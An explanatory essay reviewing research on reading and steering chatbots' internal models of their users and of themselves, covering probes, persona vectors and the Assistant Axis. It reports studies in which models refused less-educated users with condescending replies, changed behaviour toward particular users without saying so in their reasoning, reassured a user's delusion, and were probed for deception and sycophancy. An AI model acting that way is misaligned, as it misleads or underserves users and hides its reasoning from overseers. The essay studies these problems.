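Some researchers object to choosing projects by their expected use. One reply to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that it is nearly impossible to predict how the most important discoveries will change the world, citing Newton and Darwin. If so, research is also hard to rank by audience, since a basic discovery about how networks represent people could later help both developers and users.

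*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a survey by more than 25 researchers from companies, universities and non-profits, defines the field's aim as understanding the computational mechanisms behind neural networks' capabilities. That definition doesn't specify who should receive the results. Nanda and Wattenberg both co-wrote the survey, and Amodei thanked Wattenberg for comments on his essay, so people on both sides of the argument about audience often work together.

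### Letting the model explain itself

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Nanda, take an intermediate position in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025). They propose that a language model should actively help people form a better mental model of it, as a good teacher would. The model would explain itself over several turns of conversation and take the initiative, for example by offering a clarification that nobody had requested. It would also keep track of what the person knows and misunderstands, and adapt its explanations to that.

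A chatbot's user model includes its estimate of what the person knows. Viégas and Wattenberg want to display the user model, whereas Kim and colleagues want the chatbot to use it for teaching. If someone says they know nothing about gravitational waves, the chatbot can adjust its explanation without showing a gauge that reads "physics: beginner". Without an estimate of what the person knows, it would have to guess what to explain or explain everything.

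One of their hypothetical examples comes from chess. Researchers have already taught grandmasters concepts from AlphaZero, a superhuman chess program. A conversational version could detect that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with positional play, then set puzzles that introduce a new concept slightly beyond the player's level.

Kim and colleagues worry that human understanding will fall behind as language models improve. They consider this risk "particularly acute for lay people" because opaque technologies have often deepened social divides.

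They concede, however, that their approach depends on a cooperative model and could miss important behaviour in a deceptive one. They think "inspective" methods, which examine the network's internals, may be better for high-stakes work such as auditing a model for hidden goals. They also suggest that experts could combine the two in "open-model surgery", questioning a model while altering its activations and comparing its explanations with the observed effects.

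For ordinary users, sycophancy is a milder version of the same problem. Even an honest chatbot may explain its behaviour badly because, as Kim and colleagues accept, models often lack information about what causes it. Kim and colleagues also warn, citing the TalkTuner paper, that a chatbot's model of its user may affect its behaviour in subtle and undesired ways.

Their proposed test could expose some bad explanations. Let

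c = f(x, y)

be a property of an input x and the model's output y, such as whether the model refuses a request. After talking with the model, a person predicts this property for new inputs, and researchers compare each prediction ĉ with the true value c. Someone who has received a pleasant but false explanation should predict poorly. The test is difficult to repeat exactly, because each person's replies shape the explanation they get. Kim and colleagues offer examples and possible tests rather than experimental results, so it remains to be shown that these conversations improve people's predictions.

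### Who the existing tools serve

Huang, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity*, reviewed tools that let people read or change a network's internals. They classified each tool by what a person can do with it, which part of the network it uses, what that part represents and what purpose the tool serves. Their table lists eleven interfaces, of which three are for lay users:

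| Interface | What it shows | What users can do |
|---|---|---|
| TalkTuner | The model's representation of the user's demographic attributes | Inspect and steer |
| Neural Transparency | Traits that a custom chatbot is likely to show, predicted from its system prompt | Inspect |
| Multi-Turn Neural Transparency | A chatbot's traits, updated during the conversation | Inspect |

TalkTuner is the only one of the eleven that displays the user model. The other eight interfaces include Circuit Tracer, which draws the steps of a network's computation as a graph, and Goodfire Ember, which lets people inspect and steer features. Two of the eight, GAN Dissect and GAN Paint, are for image generators, not chatbots.

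The table is a set of examples, so three out of eleven is not an estimate of how the whole field divides its effort. But Huang and colleagues also conclude from their wider review that these interfaces have mainly benefited auditors and safety researchers, which they treat as a gap to fill. The imbalance does not show that experts should come first, since researchers may have built the tools they needed for their own work.

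Huang and colleagues also report that lay users generally prefer to see how confident a model is and what context it is using. These users want to control the interaction and know how far to trust an answer, and are less interested in how the network works. Giving Circuit Tracer friendlier labels would therefore probably not meet their needs.

One of the paper's speculative designs is for a recruiter, who is neither a developer nor an ordinary chatbot user. The recruiter uses an AI system to assess résumés, and it rates a candidate as having limited leadership potential. The recruiter suspects that the system is responding to the prestige of the candidate's university. The proposed tool would compare two résumés that differ only in the university's name, find where the network processes them differently, and swap those activations to see whether the assessment changes. The recruiter may be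 unable to retrain the network but can still reject its recommendation. So if readings should go to the people who can act on them, some should go to people outside the company that built the system.

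## Can the user model be read, and does it shape the answers?

The readings are useful only if the network represents its user and that representation affects what it writes. Chen and colleagues at Harvard first demonstrated both with TalkTuner, a dashboard for LLaMa2Chat-13B that displays the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status.

### Reading probes and control probes

Real conversations are rarely labeled with the user's age or income, so Chen and colleagues had language models play users with known attributes and collected 13,900 synthetic conversations. They dropped the non-binary category for gender, leaving only men and women, so the resulting gauge cannot be correct for a non-binary user.

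The researchers trained two kinds of linear probe. For a *reading probe*, they added an unfinished sentence to the conversation, such as "I think the age of this user is", and took the activations at its end, where the network is about to name an age. For a *control probe*, they took the activations at the end of the user's own message, where the network is about to begin its answer.

To test whether the probes' directions affect the model's behaviour, the researchers wrote 30 questions for each attribute. They steered the model towards a target group with the probe's weights, at a strength of N = 8, in layers 20 to 29 of 40. GPT-4 then judged whether the answers had changed to suit that group. The ranges below cover the four attributes.

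| Probe | Where it takes the activations | Best validation accuracy | Success in steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | After the added sentence | 0.94–0.98 | 0.80–0.93 |
| Control | At the end of the user's message | 0.91–0.96 | 0.93–1.00 |

Both kinds of probe predicted the attributes well, and both could change the answers. With 30 questions, a success rate of 0.93 means 28 successes and 0.80 means 24, so the control probes' advantage comes from a few questions per attribute.

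Viégas and Wattenberg showed one of the changed answers in their 2024 lecture. A user living in Boston asked for the best way to get to Hawaii for a vacation. When the user's socioeconomic status was "middle", the chatbot replied that plenty of airlines offer "direct or connecting flights". When the researchers forced the status to "low", it replied that there were no direct flights from Boston and suggested changing planes in a city such as Los Angeles or Seattle.

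These answers can't both be right, because the chatbot changed what it presented as a fact about airline schedules. If it had only suggested a cheaper ticket, it might have been making a helpful guess about the user's budget.

GPT-4's judgements are harder to interpret than this example. To judge whether an answer suited a poor person or an older adult, GPT-4 may have relied on the same stereotypes as the models that wrote the training conversations. An answer that caricatured the target group would probably have counted as a success.

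### Why the better reader steers worse

The reading probes were more accurate than the control probes but changed the answers less reliably, most likely because of the sentence added for the reading probes. "I think the age of this user is" forces the network to produce an age, so whatever it has picked up about the user's age has to affect the activations at that point, making age easy to read there. The same direction may matter less when the network is about to answer a question about flights rather than name an age. A control probe learns from the point where the answer begins, so the later layers are more likely to use its direction.

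TalkTuner uses the reading probes for its gauges and the control probes for its controls, so the number users see and the control beside it depend on different directions in the network. The added sentence also prompts the network to guess, and the network could form that guess on the spot without ever using it in an answer.

Even at a single point in the text, the best direction for reading can differ from the best one for steering. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) gives an approximate formula for the difference. Let Δμ be the difference between the average activations of two groups, and let w be the direction of a probe. Suppose that a push changes behaviour only to the extent that it points along Δμ. The steering effect S of w, relative to that of Δμ, is then roughly

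S(w) / S(Δμ) ≈ (a_w / a_Δμ) · cos(w, Δμ).

Here a_w and a_Δμ are the strengths at which the two pushes produce the same fixed level of side effects. The cosine is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles.

Suppose a network has two activations that vary independently. The first is on average 2 higher for children than for adults, and the second is 1 higher, so Δμ = (2, 1). The first varies a lot between conversations, with a standard deviation of 2, while the second has a standard deviation of only 0.5. The best linear probe gives more weight to the steadier activation. It divides each difference by the variance, which gives

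w = (2/4, 1/0.25) = (0.5, 4).

If the activations follow bell curves and the two groups are equally common, this probe classifies 87 percent of conversations correctly, compared with 73 percent for a probe with weights Δμ. But the cosine between w and Δμ is about 0.55, so a push along w has 55 percent of the effect of an equally long push along Δμ. The probe is more accurate because it relies on an activation that hardly varies, and the formula assumes that this activation contributes less to behaviour.

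*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* compared the formula with measured steering effects for 14 directions in each of six cases, including truthfulness in Llama and Qwen models. The predicted and measured curves had similar shapes, with correlations between 0.91 and 1.00. In Gemma the predictions were too low throughout, because a large part of the average difference between the two groups (Δμ) neither helps detect the property nor steers it. The average difference can therefore be an imprecise steering direction too.

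### The person or only their words

In the 2024 lecture, Viégas and Wattenberg raised an objection to their own group's probes, which they called the question of "a world model or a word model". If a user writes "I own a Rolls-Royce car!", the socioeconomic probe predicts that the user is wealthy. The probe may be reading a representation of a wealthy person or only detecting words that go with wealth.

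They tested it with a list of car brands ordered by average price, from Kia to Rolls-Royce. They put each brand into the sentence "I have a … car" and into another in which George says that his friend has one. If the probe responds only to brand names, its prediction should rise with the price in both sentences. If it reads the user, the price should affect its prediction much less in the sentence about George's friend, who may have nothing to do with the user. A third version was about the user's father's car, which is evidence about the user because people whose fathers own a Rolls-Royce tend to come from rich families.

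Viégas and Wattenberg concluded that the network builds a model of the user from the words. They treated the Hawaii example as evidence that this model then affects the answer.

The car test is evidence against the simplest kind of word model, but it doesn't rule out a slightly better one. A rule that looks for "I have" or "my dad" near an expensive brand could give the same results without representing a person. The test also covers only one attribute and one kind of clue. But unlike the 13,900 training conversations, it changes who owns the car while keeping the brand the same.

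*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) shows that the wording of those conversations is enough to predict the four attributes about as accurately as TalkTuner's probes do. Its simple classifier used no language model, only the frequencies of words, pairs of words and short strings of letters, weighted by how distinctive they were. From the user's messages alone, it reached accuracies of 0.91 to 0.98.

The paper also scored each probe by how much it improved on the wording, as a share of the improvement still possible. The reading probes improved on the wording a little for age (0.11), gender (0.27) and socioeconomic status (0.14), but did worse than the wording for education (−0.24). The control probes did worse than the wording on every attribute, with scores from −0.09 to −1.17.

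By the standard that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg later set, a linear classifier should fail on the raw input, so its success here is a serious problem. *How High Is 0.6?* concludes that the published accuracies can't show whether the network has a user model. A proper test would need conversations whose wording doesn't reveal the attribute.

This criticism doesn't apply to the steering results, since a word count made outside the network can't change what the network writes. But steering can't confirm that a probe's label is correct. A direction that represented "budget travel", and nothing about the user, could have produced the same reply about Hawaii.

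### What stereotypes do to the readings

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, made a related criticism of TalkTuner's data. The language models that played the users mostly conveyed attributes through stereotypes, so nobody could separate the effect of stereotypes on the reading from the effect of explicit statements.

The researchers built 14,000 conversations from templates to separate the effect of what users say about themselves from the effect of stereotypes. In the first message, the user either stated one fact ("Hello I am a 16-year-old") or revealed nothing. In the next six rounds, the user asked about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits that were either neutral, such as bread, or stereotypical of a group, such as miso soup for Asian users and beer for men. The study covered 13 groups, including non-binary users, and three open models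 (Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B). The researchers trained their probes only on the first messages and included a "no information" category.

The models mostly retained what users stated, some better than others. After neutral conversations, Llama's probes were still more than 90 percent accurate, while the accuracy of OLMo's age probe had dropped to 67 percent.

When users stated nothing about their identity, stereotypical topics had a large effect on the probes' classifications. Gemma's probe classified 7.4 percent of users as Asian after conversations about neutral topics and 98.8 percent after conversations about stereotypically Asian ones. For Llama's probe, the figures were 0 and 24.6 percent. When the simulated user asked "What is my race?" or a similar question, the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2 percent of their answers, so asking the chatbots would not have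 revealed this effect.

The word-model objection applies to these readings too, because the probe might be reacting to the mention of miso soup. Neplenbroek and colleagues therefore also asked questions whose answers could indirectly reveal an assumption about the user. After a stereotypically Asian conversation, they asked Llama for a story in which the user attends a festival "from my culture", and it described Korean street food and K-pop. Stereotypes had significant effects on the answers for some groups and models, but they affected the probe readings for a much wider range of groups.

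Stereotypes sometimes outweighed what users had said about themselves. Llama's probe assigned the wrong gender in up to 38.6 percent of conversations in which a user stated one gender and then discussed topics associated with another. Gemma's probe did worse for white users, non-binary users, and users with stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests. It assigned them to the stereotyped group in 56.4 to 74.2 percent of cases and to the stated group in 23.9 to 39.3 percent.

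Whether a wrong reading should worry the user depends on the model. Gemma's errors about gender also appeared in its writing. The share of its answers to indirect questions that mentioned the stereotyped gender rose by 7.8 to 26.3 percentage points. The other two models showed no consistent increase, although their probes also gave wrong readings. The same gauge that alerts Gemma's users to a real problem could therefore alarm Llama's users about errors that seldom affect its answers.

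Neplenbroek and colleagues then tried to correct the errors by steering with the probes' weights. Pushing the activations towards the identity the user had stated made that group the model's top prediction in more than 77 percent of conversations, and in all of them for many groups. Too strong a push, though, reduced the answer to just the group's name.

Pushing towards "no information" mostly failed, and answers to indirect questions mentioned the stereotyped group more often than before. With this method, a dashboard could let users replace a wrong guess with the right one, but it couldn't give them a working "stop guessing" button. A user who wanted the chatbot to ignore their race would have to tell it their race, and would then get answers that took it into account.

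Readings can also drift without any clue from the user. In neutral conversations where the user had not mentioned age, the probes for Llama and Gemma eventually read "child", which the researchers called surprising. One possible cause is that the probes were trained only on opening messages and didn't transfer to later ones. If so, an adult would see a false reading unrelated to how the chatbot was treating them.

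A display would also lag slightly when a new user takes over the conversation. *Do LLMs change their minds about their users and know it* describes age probes on Llama-3.2-3B, a very small model, in simulated conversations where the user changes midway. The probes' reading switched at once if the first user announced that they were leaving. Otherwise, the switch usually took one or two turns and was quickest when the new user was an adolescent.

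### Comparing readings with the network's own assumptions

TalkTuner's accuracy figures measure how often its readings match the attribute assigned to the synthetic user. A dashboard's readings need to be compared with the network's user model instead, because the dashboard has to show that model even when it is wrong about the user.

In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) at Transluce addressed this by defining a network's *revealed belief* as the assumption about the user that its answers show. If someone asks where to renew a driver's licence and the chatbot suggests an office in Tokyo, the revealed belief is that the user lives in Japan. The researchers generated several answers to such questions and used another model, GPT-4.1-mini, to identify the assumption in each.

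They then trained activation decoders using LatentQA, a method that Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced in 2024. Each decoder starts as a copy of the network it will read. It receives that network's activations and a question in words, such as "What does the model think the user's nationality is?", and is trained to give the answer that matches the revealed belief. Unlike a linear probe, which reads one attribute, a decoder can in principle answer questions about attributes that were not in its training data.

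Choi and colleagues used three sets of data:

- **SynthSys** covers 80 attributes. The system prompt contains a fact about the user, for example that they exercise a few times a month, and the user asks something to which it is relevant, such as how many calories to eat. After the researchers removed examples in which the answer didn't reflect the fact, 78,964 remained for Llama-3.1-8B and 109,514 for Llama-3.1-70B. They held back six attributes, including gender and age group, to test whether the decoder could generalise.
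- **SelfDescribe** consists of remarks by invented users that hint at gender, country, occupation or religion. One user can't start the day without kimchi stew.
- **PRISM** consists of real conversations between people and chatbots, along with the participants' answers to a survey about themselves.

The decoder received activations only from the user's message, so it couldn't simply copy the fact from the system prompt.

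PRISM is the hardest test because real people seldom give such obvious hints. For Llama-3.1-8B, the decoder matched the user's actual gender in 61 percent of cases, compared with 56 percent when Choi and colleagues asked the chatbot directly. It matched the network's revealed belief in 73 percent, which was better than a linear probe trained on the users' actual genders. The decoder therefore matched the network's belief more often than the truth, as a gauge of that belief should. But it still misreported the belief in about one in four conversations, even though the researchers had kept only those in which two different prompts revealed the same gender.

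Asking directly worked much worse on the larger model. For Llama-3.1-70B, the decoder identified the user's gender in 47 percent of the PRISM conversations, while asking an open question produced the right answer in 26 percent and asking a multiple-choice question in 6 percent. Choi and colleagues suggest that asking may become less reliable as models become more capable. They also found that asking often worked well for attributes other than gender, which are less controversial for a chatbot to guess aloud. For those attributes in SelfDescribe, asking was more accurate than a decoder that had not been trained on the held-back attributes.

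The revealed belief depends on how researchers ask for it. When Choi and colleagues told the Llama models to write a third-person story about the user, the main character was almost always female. Viégas and Wattenberg had suggested a similar prompt to reveal a chatbot's guess about gender in English, but it would have been misleading with these models. Choi and colleagues got more balanced results by asking for a Wikipedia infobox or an obituary. They found no suitable prompts for the larger model or for other attributes in PRISM, so in those cases they could compare the readings only with the truth about the user.

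Their causal tests found, as TalkTuner had, that a decoder can read a user attribute accurately and still be poor at steering it. The researchers adjusted the activations in 20 small steps until the decoder gave a different answer about the user, then checked whether the network's own answers had changed. A decoder that read only a middle layer was about as accurate as one that read every layer, but it steered poorly. Steering through the all-layer decoder worked for most of the attribute changes they tried. Training data also affected steering. A decoder trained on Pan and colleagues' more general examples read SelfDescribe almost perfectly but steered worse than Transluce's.

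In another test, the researchers changed the network without using the decoder. They traced which neurons most influenced the network's assumption about the user's country, and selected 14 for France, 26 for India and 8 for South Korea. When they turned up the neurons for France, the chatbot increasingly treated the user as French, and the decoder's reading followed fairly closely, although the decoder had not been trained on such interventions. Because the researchers chose the neurons by their effect on the answers, this test is better evidence than steering through the decoder that a gauge can track something the network uses. The test covered three countries in one small model.

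*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) extends the work to 13 attributes in three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It compresses the user model into a single "user vector", and attributes are nearly as easy to read from this vector as from the full activations. This would be convenient for a dashboard, because every gauge could use the same vector.

The same paper reports the strength of its steering relative to the average size of the activations, so strengths can be compared across models, unlike TalkTuner's N = 8. The search for the best strength covered values from about an eighth of that average to about twice it. Steering at twice the size of the activations may put the network in a state that no real conversation would produce. If the answers change only at such strengths, the result is weak evidence about how the network responds to users without steering.

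### Worse answers for some users

The case for showing users a chatbot's assumptions about them is stronger if those assumptions worsen the answers some people get. Few users would need to see the assumptions if the chatbot used them only to choose better examples or simpler words.

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, tested this with multiple-choice questions. They put a short biography of the user before each question and varied the user's education, command of English and country. The questions came from TruthfulQA, which contains 817 questions about common misconceptions, and from a set of 1,000 science exam questions. The correct answers did not depend on the biography.

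On TruthfulQA, GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 8B were all significantly less accurate for users with less education and for non-native speakers of English than when the prompt included no user biography. The differences were smaller on the science questions, and GPT-4's were not significant for less educated users. Among highly educated users, country made little difference to GPT-4's and Llama's accuracy, but Claude was significantly less accurate for users from Iran.

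Claude also refused to answer less educated, non-native speakers almost 11 percent of the time, compared with 3.61 percent when it was given no user biography. When the researchers read its refusals to less educated users, they found condescending or mocking language in about 44 percent. In one reply, Claude said the question seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". Claude gave other users the correct answers to many of the questions it refused.

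Accuracy dropped most for people who were both less educated and non-native speakers. TalkTuner's probes treat each attribute as independent of the others, so separate gauges could miss a problem that mainly affects people with a particular combination of attributes.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues published the study in conference proceedings in March 2026, but the models they tested date from 2024. The set-up is also unusual, since few people give a biography before asking a science question, and the researchers warn that their generated biographies may exaggerate the effect. The study shows that information about the user changes the quality of the answers, but the researchers didn't examine activations, so they haven't shown that this happens through a user model that a probe could detect.

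The evidence on newer models is about a narrower kind of assumption. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues tested whether a chatbot behaves differently when it recognises the user in *User awareness in frontier models*. They gave Claude models the names, email addresses and professional backgrounds of 280 people, including 70 well-known figures in AI and 70 members of the general public, and set the models tasks unrelated to who was asking.

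On average, the famous AI figures made little difference. Claude Sonnet 5's confidence that it would act as it had just promised was 1.4 percentage points lower for them than for ordinary users. Some individuals had larger effects. For Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, confidence was 5 points lower, and Claude was 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious. For Emily Bender, the linguist who co-wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Claude was 14 points more likely to treat such requests as suspicious and 13 points less likely to give substantive help.

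In the main experiments by Zhong and colleagues, the models' written reasoning explicitly mentioned the user's identity in only 118 of 14,066 trials. The researchers then tested 24 models from several companies, and 22 were less confident with Askell than with ordinary users. Earlier models had often mentioned the user in their reasoning. The latest GPT and Claude models did so in less than 3 percent of cases, but their behaviour still shifted.

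A user or auditor who relied on the chatbot's reasoning would therefore miss most of these shifts. Zhong and colleagues measured only behaviour, so they can't say whether a probe would have detected them. They found similar shifts in confidence and grading in GLM-5.2. Because that model is open, outside researchers could look for the user's identity in its activations and test whether removing that information makes the shifts disappear.

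## Can the system model be read?

A reading of "age" is plainly about the user, but it is less clear what a reading of the system model is about. Viégas and Wattenberg define the system model loosely enough to include features that predict a chatbot's behaviour without being its representation of itself. For example, activation along some direction might rise whenever the network processes flattering text. This would help predict a flattering answer, but the activation would also rise when the user pasted in a flattering letter. The direction would then represent flattery in general rather than the chatbot's own flattery.

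The difference affects how designers should label a gauge. They can use "This answer resembles flattery" if the feature only correlates with flattering text, but they need evidence that the feature concerns the chatbot's own behavior before using "The chatbot is trying to please you."

Most of the features that researchers can read so far predict behaviour, and there is less evidence of features that represent the chatbot itself. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) reviews some of this evidence. The clearest case is a direction that Ackerman and Panickssery found in Llama 3 8B, which responds when the model correctly recognises a text as its own. Steering along it makes the model claim or deny that it wrote a text. This direction seems to be about the model, but few users would want a gauge for it. Most of the features that users would want to see, such as sycophancy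 and deception, predict behaviour.

### How to compute a persona vector

A persona vector is a direction in the activations that corresponds to a character trait. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere introduced the method in 2025. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, applied it to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, to give people who design their own chatbots a forecast of how these will behave. They chose five traits that a designer might want (empathy, sociality, encouragement, funniness and formality) and three for safety (sycophancy, hallucination and toxicity). For empathy, the procedure was as follows:

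1. Another model, Claude Haiku 3.5, wrote five pairs of system prompts. One prompt in each pair called for compassion and the other for detachment.
2. Haiku also wrote 40 questions that would bring out the trait, such as how to support a friend who has just lost a job.
3. Llama answered every question under every prompt, which gave 400 answers.
4. GPT-4.1-mini rated the empathy of each answer from 0 to 100. The researchers kept answers to the compassionate prompts that scored above 50 and answers to the detached prompts that scored below 50.
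5. They averaged the activations over the tokens of each answer and then over each group of answers.

The persona vector b is the difference between the two group averages:

b = μ⁺ − μ⁻.

*Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) uses a stricter filter in step 4. It keeps a question only if both of its answers pass, so every question kept has an answer in both groups.

The filter is necessary because a model doesn't always follow the system prompt. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tried to extract vectors for 53 traits from two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. When the system prompt contained the word "evil", gpt-oss-20b refused to produce any examples, so there was nothing to average. The researchers instead extracted the vector from a fine-tuned variant and transferred it to the original model. Safety training can therefore make it harder to build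 a gauge for the traits people most want to watch.

Zeng and colleagues also tested how far steering could move each trait. They called a trait "natural" if the model already scored at least 70 out of 100 for it and steering added no more than 10 points. They called it "steerable" if it started below 70 and rose by at least 10. In Qwen3-8B, 28 of the 53 traits were steerable, compared with 18 in gpt-oss-20b, so controls designed for one model may not suit another. All nine traits related to carrying out tasks, including "goal-oriented" and "ethical", were natural in both models. A gauge for such a trait would probably stay near the top of its scale whatever the conversation. Steering had its largest effects on hyperbole, hallucination and sycophancy. The scores came from gpt-oss-20b, one of the two models studied, although its ratings followed a similar pattern to GPT-4.1-mini's on the three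 traits the researchers checked.

Persona vectors don't depend on the network having a chatbot identity. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) follows vectors for four traits, including evil and sycophancy, through the pretraining of two open models. During pretraining, a network learns to continue all sorts of text but not yet to play an assistant, so a sycophancy vector from that stage can only represent sycophancy as it appears in the writing of many people and characters. The paper describes persona vectors as a summary of the network's representations, not a complete account of the mechanism behind them.

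### From a vector to a score

Karny and colleagues turned each vector into a *persona score*. They took the activations a at the last token of a chatbot's system prompt and computed

s = a·b / ‖b‖.

Here a·b is the same kind of sum that a linear probe computes, and ‖b‖ is the length of the persona vector. The score measures how far the activations extend in the direction of the trait. If a = (2, 1) and b = (3, 4), then a·b = 10, ‖b‖ = 5 and s = 2. The score uses only the system prompt, so it can be computed before the user writes anything.

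The range of raw scores varied widely by trait, so the researchers rescaled the scores to run from −1 to 1. Haiku wrote 50 prompts per trait that expressed the trait or its opposite as strongly as possible, and the most extreme scores among them set the ends of the scale. A reading of 1 for empathy means that the prompt scored as high as the highest-scoring prompt Haiku wrote for that trait, not that the chatbot will always be empathetic.

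The wording of a prompt also affected its score in ways unrelated to its meaning. Short prompts got more extreme scores than longer ones with the same meaning, and the scores were stable only for complete, properly punctuated sentences. A designer who deleted a redundant sentence could see a gauge jump even if the chatbot behaved as before.

The display labels each end of the scale, so a negative sycophancy score appears as "honest" and a negative hallucination score as "truthful". These labels are too strong, because a chatbot can be rude and dishonest at the same time. A low sycophancy score is evidence only that the prompt doesn't resemble prompts for flattery.

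### How well the scores track the traits

To test the scores, Karny and colleagues asked Haiku for system prompts that expressed each trait at levels from 1 to 5, with five prompts per level. They then used R² to measure how closely the scores followed the levels. An R² of 1 would mean the scores rose in a straight line with the level, and an R² of 0 would mean no linear relationship.

| Trait | R² |
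|---|---|
| Empathy, sociality, formality, funniness, toxicity | 0.73–0.90 |
| Sycophancy, encouragement | 0.56–0.57 |
| Hallucination | 0.34 |

Sycophancy and hallucination, two of the three traits included for safety, are among the three traits read least accurately. These figures are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose to read the layer that gave the highest average R² on the same prompts.

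The test compared the scores with the level each prompt was supposed to express, not with the chatbot's behaviour. A high R² for formality shows that the network's activations differ between prompts that call for high and low formality. But the wording of those prompts also differs, so the scores may reflect only the wording. TalkTuner's accuracy figures have the same problem.

Karny and colleagues attribute the poor result for hallucination to the complexity of the behaviour, which is hard to bring out consistently. They also suggest that refusals may have left fewer useful examples of the safety traits. A simpler reason to expect a poor forecast of hallucination is that the score is computed before anyone asks a question, and whether a chatbot invents a fact depends largely on whether it knows the answer to the particular question.

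### The Assistant Axis and drift

A persona vector measures one trait, but Lu and colleagues looked for the directions that best distinguish whole characters in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles and collected 1,200 answers per role. In all three models, the largest difference between roles was how much they resembled the default assistant. Evaluators and consultants were among the most similar to it, and bards and ghosts were among the least.

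The researchers then defined the *Assistant Axis* as the average activations of the model behaving normally, minus the average for all the roles it had fully adopted. Pushing the activations away from the assistant end changed how the models described themselves. When asked its name while playing a debugger, Qwen normally gave its real name and said it was a language model. After this change to its activations, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over ten years of experience.

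This makes the axis the closest thing so far to a gauge of who the chatbot "is", but it may not represent a self. The researchers also steered two base models, which had never been trained as assistants, towards the assistant end. The models' descriptions of their purpose shifted towards jobs such as therapist and consultant. The axis seems to have first represented helpful people and only later become associated with an AI.

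Lu and colleagues tested whether models leave the assistant character during long conversations. Three other models played the users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations for each of four subjects. The tested models stayed close to the assistant end when the subject was coding or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI.

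The latest user message mattered more than the model's earlier position, although the word "drift" suggests a gradual slide. A regression using only the meaning of that message predicted where the next answer would fall on the axis with an R² of 0.53 to 0.77, but it predicted the change from the previous answer with an R² of only 0.10. A gauge of the axis would therefore largely reflect what the user had just written. Someone who had confided in a chatbot about a bereavement would see the gauge move but might learn little new from it.

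The reading would be more useful if it predicted harmful answers. In another experiment, a model played a role and answered a harmless question, then received one of 440 harmful requests. The further the first answer was from the assistant end, the more often the model complied, but the correlation was moderate (0.39 to 0.52). The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant end, yet the demon gave more harmful answers. Models near the assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers, so a reading there is more informative than one at the other end, where many harmless characters also fall.

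Some of the long conversations did go badly wrong. Qwen assured a simulated user who believed they had discovered AI sentience that they were not losing touch with reality, and its position on the axis stayed low throughout. Replaying the conversation with *activation capping* produced measured answers. Capping replaces the activations h with

h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0),

where v is the axis and τ is the lowest position allowed. If v has length 1, τ is 5 and the activations are at 3, the formula adds 2v and brings them up to 5. At 7, it changes nothing. In Qwen and Llama, capping reduced harmful answers to prompts designed to change the model's character by nearly 60 percent, with no loss on four tests of ability. This is good evidence that the axis affects behaviour. It also means that a provider could act on the reading automatically, without displaying it to a user who may be in no state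 to interpret it.

None of the three models was a frontier model or used explicit reasoning, and the users were simulated. Lu and colleagues also think the assumption that a single straight direction captures the assistant character is "likely flawed".

### Probes for deception, high stakes and sycophancy

The most important readings for a user would be whether the chatbot is deceiving or flattering them. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) built probes for these two behaviours and for high-stakes situations in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They report AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random example of the behaviour higher than a random example without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The table shows the best of five probes on each set.

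| Behaviour | Examples like the training data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 1.000 | 0.992 where only the context made an answer deceptive; 0.706 where the answers themselves differed |
| High stakes | 0.996 | 0.774 on real conversations |
| Sycophancy | 0.976 | 0.879 on arithmetic |

The deception probes were trained on the beginnings of true statements that the model made after a system prompt called it either honest or deceptive. They worked almost perfectly on new examples of the same design, where the honest and deceptive answers had identical words and only the situation differed. They did much worse when a character with a motive to lie gave either a true or a false answer, which is closer to what a user would worry about. In that test, the best probe ranked a deceptive answer above an honest one only 71 percent of the time.

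Larger models may be easier to read. A probe for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, built by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reached 0.964 on the same role-playing test. Bajwa and Poesio think size is the most plausible reason for the gap. But they also cite a comparison in which the same probe for high stakes improved only from 0.887 on a model with 8 billion parameters to 0.916 on one with 70 billion. Differences in how the researchers built the probes may account for part of the gap on the role-playing test.

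The sycophancy result is probably weaker than it looks. In the training examples, a professor states a belief, such as that Bishkek is in Germany, and the assistant either agrees or gives the right answer. Agreement counts as sycophantic only if the belief is false. The arithmetic test used the same format, with claims such as 18 − 12 = 5.

Bajwa and Poesio acknowledge that they didn't check whether their probes could distinguish sycophantic agreement from honest agreement. Users can already see when a chatbot agrees with them, so a gauge that detected only agreement would give them no new information. Every sycophantic answer agrees with the professor, as do 29 percent of the other answers in the training data. By a rough calculation, a probe that detected only agreement would rank sycophantic answers above the 71 percent of other answers that disagree and tie them with the rest, for an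 AUROC of 0.71 + 0.29 × 0.5 ≈ 0.86. If the arithmetic examples had the same mix, that would be close to the best probe's 0.88.

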